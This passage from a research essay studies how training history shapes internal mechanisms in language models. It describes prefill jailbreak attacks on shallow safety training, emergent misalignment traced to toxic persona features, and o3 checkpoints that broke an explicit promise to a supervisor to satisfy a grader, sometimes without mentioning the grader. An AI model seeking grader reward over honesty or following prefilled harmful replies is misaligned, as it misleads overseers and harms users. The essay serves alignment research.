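| Moves predicted correctly | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Random guessing |
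|---|---|---|---|
| First move | 41.5% | 66.5% | 25% |
| First five moves | 7.3% | Lower than before reasoning | 0.1% |

The activations contained some information about later moves, but 7.3% is far from a complete plan. A decoder could also beat random guessing just by learning that agents tend to keep moving in the same direction. After the reasoning, the next move was easier to decode, but the map and the longer plan were harder.

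The researchers could not show that the model used what they had decoded. Swapping activations at a single layer, at the tokens where they had read the map, had no effect. The model's moves changed only when the researchers swapped activations at all layers, and only at the tokens that described the grid or those just before the move. So they decoded a world model and part of a plan, but did not establish that the model stored a goal or performed a search.

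These grids also cannot test whether long plans have to be written out, because a shallow circuit can find the shortest route on a known map. A better test would use problems in which each step depends on the last, and increase the number of steps while keeping the amount of information the same. Models would first have to answer without written reasoning. If depth is the limit, looped models should solve longer problems than otherwise similar models that go through their layers once, and allowing written reasoning should help most on the longest problems.

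GPT-OSS-20B also sometimes detoured from its assigned goal to collect a key it didn't need. When it needed the key to open a door on the way, it collected the key and reached the goal every time. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were toward the key. They suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. A developer could not have predicted these detours just from knowing where the model represented its goal.

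## Training history as a rival explanation

Language models usually learn to refuse after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which they learn to predict text. By then a model can already recognize a request about fraud and write an apology, so fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, may only have to connect the two. If small additions like this tend to take the form of a single direction, refusal has one because of when and how developers trained it, regardless of what parts the function has.

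This explanation and the five-step forecast lead to different predictions about other behaviors. If training history determines whether a behavior has a simple control point, a complicated behavior should still have one when the model learned it late and from few examples, while a simple behavior that the model practiced throughout pretraining need not.

### Intrinsic dimension

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured how many numbers fine-tuning has to adjust. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight. They instead set the weights to

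θ = θ₀ + Pz

where θ₀ is the list of pretrained weights, P is a fixed random matrix, and z is a short list of numbers, the only ones that training changes. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest length of z that gives good results, for example 90% of the performance of ordinary fine-tuning. For the language model RoBERTa and a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, 200 numbers were enough.

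Pretraining lowered the intrinsic dimension of later tasks, and this dimension tended to be lower for larger models after the same number of pretraining updates. We would expect this if fine-tuning mostly reuses what a model has already learned.

However, a low intrinsic dimension does not mean the change is confined to one part of the network. Because P is random, adjusting one number in z shifts weights throughout the network, so a change that two hundred numbers describe completely would still affect weights everywhere.

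### Rank-one changes

A rank-one change to a weight matrix W is closer to what researchers mean by a direction:

W′ = W + s·uvᵀ, so W′x = Wx + s(v·x)u

The new term works like a single component in stochastic parameter decomposition. It reads the activation along v and writes along u, with strength s. For refusal, v might measure harm and u might be the refusal direction. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, u and v together contain 8,192 numbers, compared with about 16.8 million in the whole matrix.

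The mathematics of gradient descent gives a reason to expect such changes from light training. For a single example, the gradient of the loss L with respect to W is

∂L/∂W = δxᵀ

where δ describes how the loss depends on the layer's output. This is already a rank-one matrix. Over many examples, the gradients add up to Σδᵢxᵢᵀ. If every example calls for the same correction δ, the sum is δ(Σxᵢ)ᵀ, which still has rank one however varied the inputs are. In longer training, the corrections change as the network changes, so more directions accumulate.

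The argument depends on the task as well as the schedule. Examples of refusal all require a similar correction that makes refusal more likely. A thousand unrelated facts require many different corrections, so even brief training on them could produce a high-rank weight change. Refusal is a poor behavior for distinguishing the two explanations because its single choice at the output both reduces the number of units the function needs and keeps the weight change simple.

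Reasoning is a harder case for an explanation based on task structure, since solving mathematical problems presumably takes many different parts. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, studied how reinforcement learning improves it. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers or actions, and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. Any weight change can be written as a sum of rank-one terms, ordered by size:

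ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Keeping only the largest term recovered over 99% of the improvement in reasoning. This term also grew along a nearly straight line during training, so Cai and colleagues could extrapolate it from early checkpoints. This sped up training by up to 2.5 times while keeping over 96% of the reasoning performance. They tested eight language models and seven training algorithms.

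A simple change can thus improve a complicated ability. Strengthening an existing skill may take little adjustment even if the skill uses most of the network. Also, because a language model has many weight matrices, a rank-one change to each of them still involves many pairs of directions.

The same distinction would explain why removing one direction eliminated refusals in OLMo even though dozens of attention heads contributed to the signal. Pretraining could have built the many components that recognize harmful requests, and late training could have added the narrow connection between them and the reply.

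### Safety training and the first few words

Late training can also be light in that it changes only a small part of each reply. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi and colleagues examined open Llama 2 and Gemma models and found that standard safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of the output. Pretraining may make further changes unnecessary. Any model trained on enough text will probably continue a reply that begins "I'm sorry, but" as a refusal, so the safety training examples do little to change the later words.

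This leaves a model open to prefill attacks, in which the attacker writes the first words of the reply, such as "Sure, here are the steps", and lets the model continue. Qi and colleagues designed a fine-tuning method that protects the model's probabilities for the early tokens, which makes safety training harder to undo. "Depth" here means position in the reply, not the number of layers, and Qi and colleagues note that safety could also be deep or shallow in other ways.

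The training schedule affects this kind of depth. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared direct preference optimization, a standard method that trains on pairs of good and bad replies, with a version that presents the training in stages. It measured how strongly each trained model suppressed the tokens of 200 unsafe replies, up to position 128. Staged training produced about three times as much total suppression in all three models tested. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression was 9.0 with staged training and 3.3 with the standard method, so the gain extended beyond the opening tokens. The models trained in stages also resisted prefill attacks better.

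This experiment kept the desired behavior the same and changed only the training, yet the results differed threefold. A forecast based on the function alone could not have predicted this difference. However, the experiment measured positions in the text, so we can't tell from it whether staged training also led the model to use more heads or directions.

A model's recognition of harm persists further into a reply than its tendency to refuse. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of an assistant's turn into the middle of a reply and read the model's activations there. The further a harmful reply had progressed, the more clearly these activations distinguished it from a harmless one. The signal was much weaker at the reply's ordinary tokens. So the model still recognizes harm as it writes, but the usual training gives this recognition little influence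 after the opening.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Emergent misalignment is the clearest case in which the function that developers train differs from the behavior they get. It occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad output, such as code with security holes, makes a model behave harmfully in unrelated conversations. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) reports it in models fine-tuned on incorrect data from many domains, in reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, and in models without safety training.

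They traced the effect to features that represent kinds of character, or personas. Fine-tuning on bad outputs activated several "misaligned persona" features, including one for a toxic persona that had an especially strong effect. Adding these features to a model's activations made it more misaligned, and subtracting them made it less so. In some cases the researchers could tell from the toxic persona feature that a training procedure was causing misalignment before it showed in the model's answers. A small amount of fine-tuning on harmless data, even data unrelated to safety, could reverse the misalignment.

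If the relevant direction existed before fine-tuning, different kinds of bad data should lead to the same direction. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) summarizes two studies that found this pattern. Soligo and colleagues (2025) reported that independently fine-tuned models converge on nearly the same direction in activation space. Arturi and colleagues (2025) reported that different narrow tasks change overlapping, low-rank parts of the weights.

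Similar training could create similar directions from scratch, so convergence alone doesn't prove that the direction came first. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* therefore extracted the persona subspace before training any misaligned model, then compared its influence with that of random subspaces of the same rank to control for general damage.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the origin of these features in four open models. They used sparse autoencoders to compare each model before and after fine-tuning, and found that bad training data strengthened features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features for safety and for being an assistant. Steering a single feature caused an aligned model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. Steering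 in the opposite direction returned misaligned models almost to their original rates of misalignment. They then searched a million web documents from an open pretraining collection for text associated with the features, and repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

The formula for a rank-one change suggests why narrow training would have such broad effects. If x̄ is the average activation on the training prompts and x′ is the activation on a new prompt, the change adds a multiple of u proportional to x̄·x′. Prompts about code share much of their activation with other prompts, such as whatever marks a question to an assistant, so some of the change reaches conversations unrelated to code. The training data contain no examples that would limit this spread.

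Counting the parts of "write insecure code" would not have helped predict this result. The estimate changes if one counts only what has to be added to the pretrained model, because strengthening a persona that already exists requires adding very little. But how much has to be added depends on the particular model and the text it was trained on, so it can't be derived from the behavior alone.

### How reward-seeking spreads

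Reinforcement learning can be much more extensive than the fine-tuning in these experiments, and it is more directly relevant to goal pursuit. A model trained this way may learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it believes will earn reward from the grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. The two tendencies lead to the same behavior as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

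Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what a model believes. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI leadership that valued honesty, while the other set reversed these preferences. Then they gave both copies a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

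They applied the method to early and late checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training:

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The difference matters more than the individual rates, because the documents may have made the models more honest in general just by discussing honesty. In 14 coding evaluations, the models also became more likely, on average, to side with the grader on matters of style, such as which kind of loop to use, during training. When the documents described a conflict between two authorities other than the grader, the models' behavior changed comparatively little during training. In another test, training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat for reward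 raised the average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

The result may not hold for reinforcement learning in general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, which has public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The o3 and Olmo 3 training runs differ in too many ways to tell which difference explains the conflicting results.

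Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Such measurements would let researchers test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

One of these arguments concerns variety. The blog post *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to support the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. The model builds on the replicator equation from evolutionary theory. Let p be the share of attempts in which the model reasons about its reward, g the extra reward that this earns, and a the speed of learning. Then

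dp/dt = a·g·p(1 − p)

If g is positive, p rises, slowly at first and then faster. It grows about nine times as fast at 10% as at 1%, because training can reinforce a way of thinking only when the model uses it. Small differences before reinforcement learning can therefore have large effects. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls this "rich-get-richer" dynamics and uses it to argue for paying attention to a model's state before that stage.

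Varied training environments can favor general strategies over narrow habits because practice can transfer between environments. Suppose a fixed amount of practice is divided equally among 100 environments. A habit useful in only one gets 1% of the practice. If a tenth of the benefit of practicing a general strategy in one environment carries over to each of the others, the strategy gets the equivalent of 10.9% in every environment, almost 11 times as much. With a single environment, the habit and the strategy would get the same amount of practice.

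In the simulations in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking became more common as the environments became more varied. The simulations assumed that it earned more reward on average than more specific skills and transferred at least as well. The post describes some of its assumptions as unrealistic, including that getting better at a task in the ordinary way doesn't help a model that is reasoning about reward. A reader pointed out that arithmetic generalizes well too, without being a form of reward-seeking. Transfer favors general strategies of any kind, most of which are harmless.

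This resembles the argument that a network saves units by representing a target once and using it for many decisions, but it concerns which strategy spreads, not where in the network the strategy is. Practice in one environment can help in another only if some of the same weights matter in both, and these could be a few weights in one layer or millions throughout the network. Højmark and colleagues measured behavior, so their results are equally compatible with a single direction for "what the grader wants" and with a diffuse mechanism.

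Part of the mechanism may also be in the written reasoning. In tests aimed at reward-seeking, the two o3 checkpoints discussed the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts and acted to satisfy it in 39% to 42%. So in at least some transcripts they acted to satisfy the grader without mentioning it, and researchers would have to look inside the model to explain those actions.

### Separating task structure from training history

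Existing results count against the simplest version of each explanation. GPT-2 small learned indirect object identification without fine-tuning for it, and a few percent of its connections are sufficient for the task. A small sufficient circuit therefore doesn't require late, light training. Late training doesn't guarantee an easy control point either. GPT-OSS-20B learned to refuse after pretraining, but none of the directions Reblitz-Richardson tried could control its refusals without making the output incoherent.

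A direct test would vary a policy's structure and its training history independently. Researchers could define two refusal policies based on the same five judgments, an additive one in which each judgment contributes separately and an interacting one in which the effect of a judgment depends on the others. Replies would have the same form under both policies, so both would need the same kind of correction at the output. Some models would see examples of their policy throughout training, and others would see the same number of examples only at the end.

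| Policy | When the model learns it | Prediction if structure decides | Prediction if history decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Throughout | Compact | Diffuse |
| Additive | At the end | Compact | Compact |
| Interacting | Throughout | Diffuse | Diffuse |
| Interacting | At the end | Diffuse | Compact |

Only the first and last rows distinguish between the two explanations. If refusal in current models is mostly a sum of separate considerations, those models belong in the second row, where finding a direction that controls refusal supports both explanations equally.

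The models would have to follow their policies equally well on new prompts, because a model that saw the interacting policy only briefly might learn a simpler, additive approximation of it. Its mechanism could then be compact because the function it learned was simple. That result would support the structural explanation while appearing to refute it.

Researchers would also have to separate the timing of training from the amount. They could train another group of models on many more examples at the end. If those models' mechanisms were as compact as those of the models trained on few, timing would matter more than amount. To test the role of reuse, researchers could remove text relevant to one of the judgments from pretraining. Late training would then have to build that judgment instead of connecting an existing one, and the resulting change should need more directions.

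Researchers could count both the directions needed to control refusal and the components that supply most of the signal, using the same methods for every model and several random seeds for each condition. They can't use the rank of the weight change here, because a model that learned its policy throughout training has no earlier version without that policy.

Several experiments cover parts of this design. The study of staged safety training changed the schedule but measured only the reply tokens. Abbe and colleagues trained the same network on functions of different structure, a staircase and a parity, but tested only whether it learned them, not how it arranged them internally. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) varied training history on a larger scale. They trained agents on more than 100 task sequences and observed them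 in over 250 unfamiliar environments, where salient features drove how the agents' goals generalized. This is also evidence about behavior and leaves open whether different histories put the same goal in different parts of the network.

Olmo 3's published checkpoints would allow a partial test that takes less compute. Researchers could measure how many directions control refusal, and how many heads contribute to it, before and after each late stage of training. If the heads already carried a signal of harm before safety training and only their effect on the reply changed, training history would explain the control point. It would still not explain why the signal was spread over those heads.
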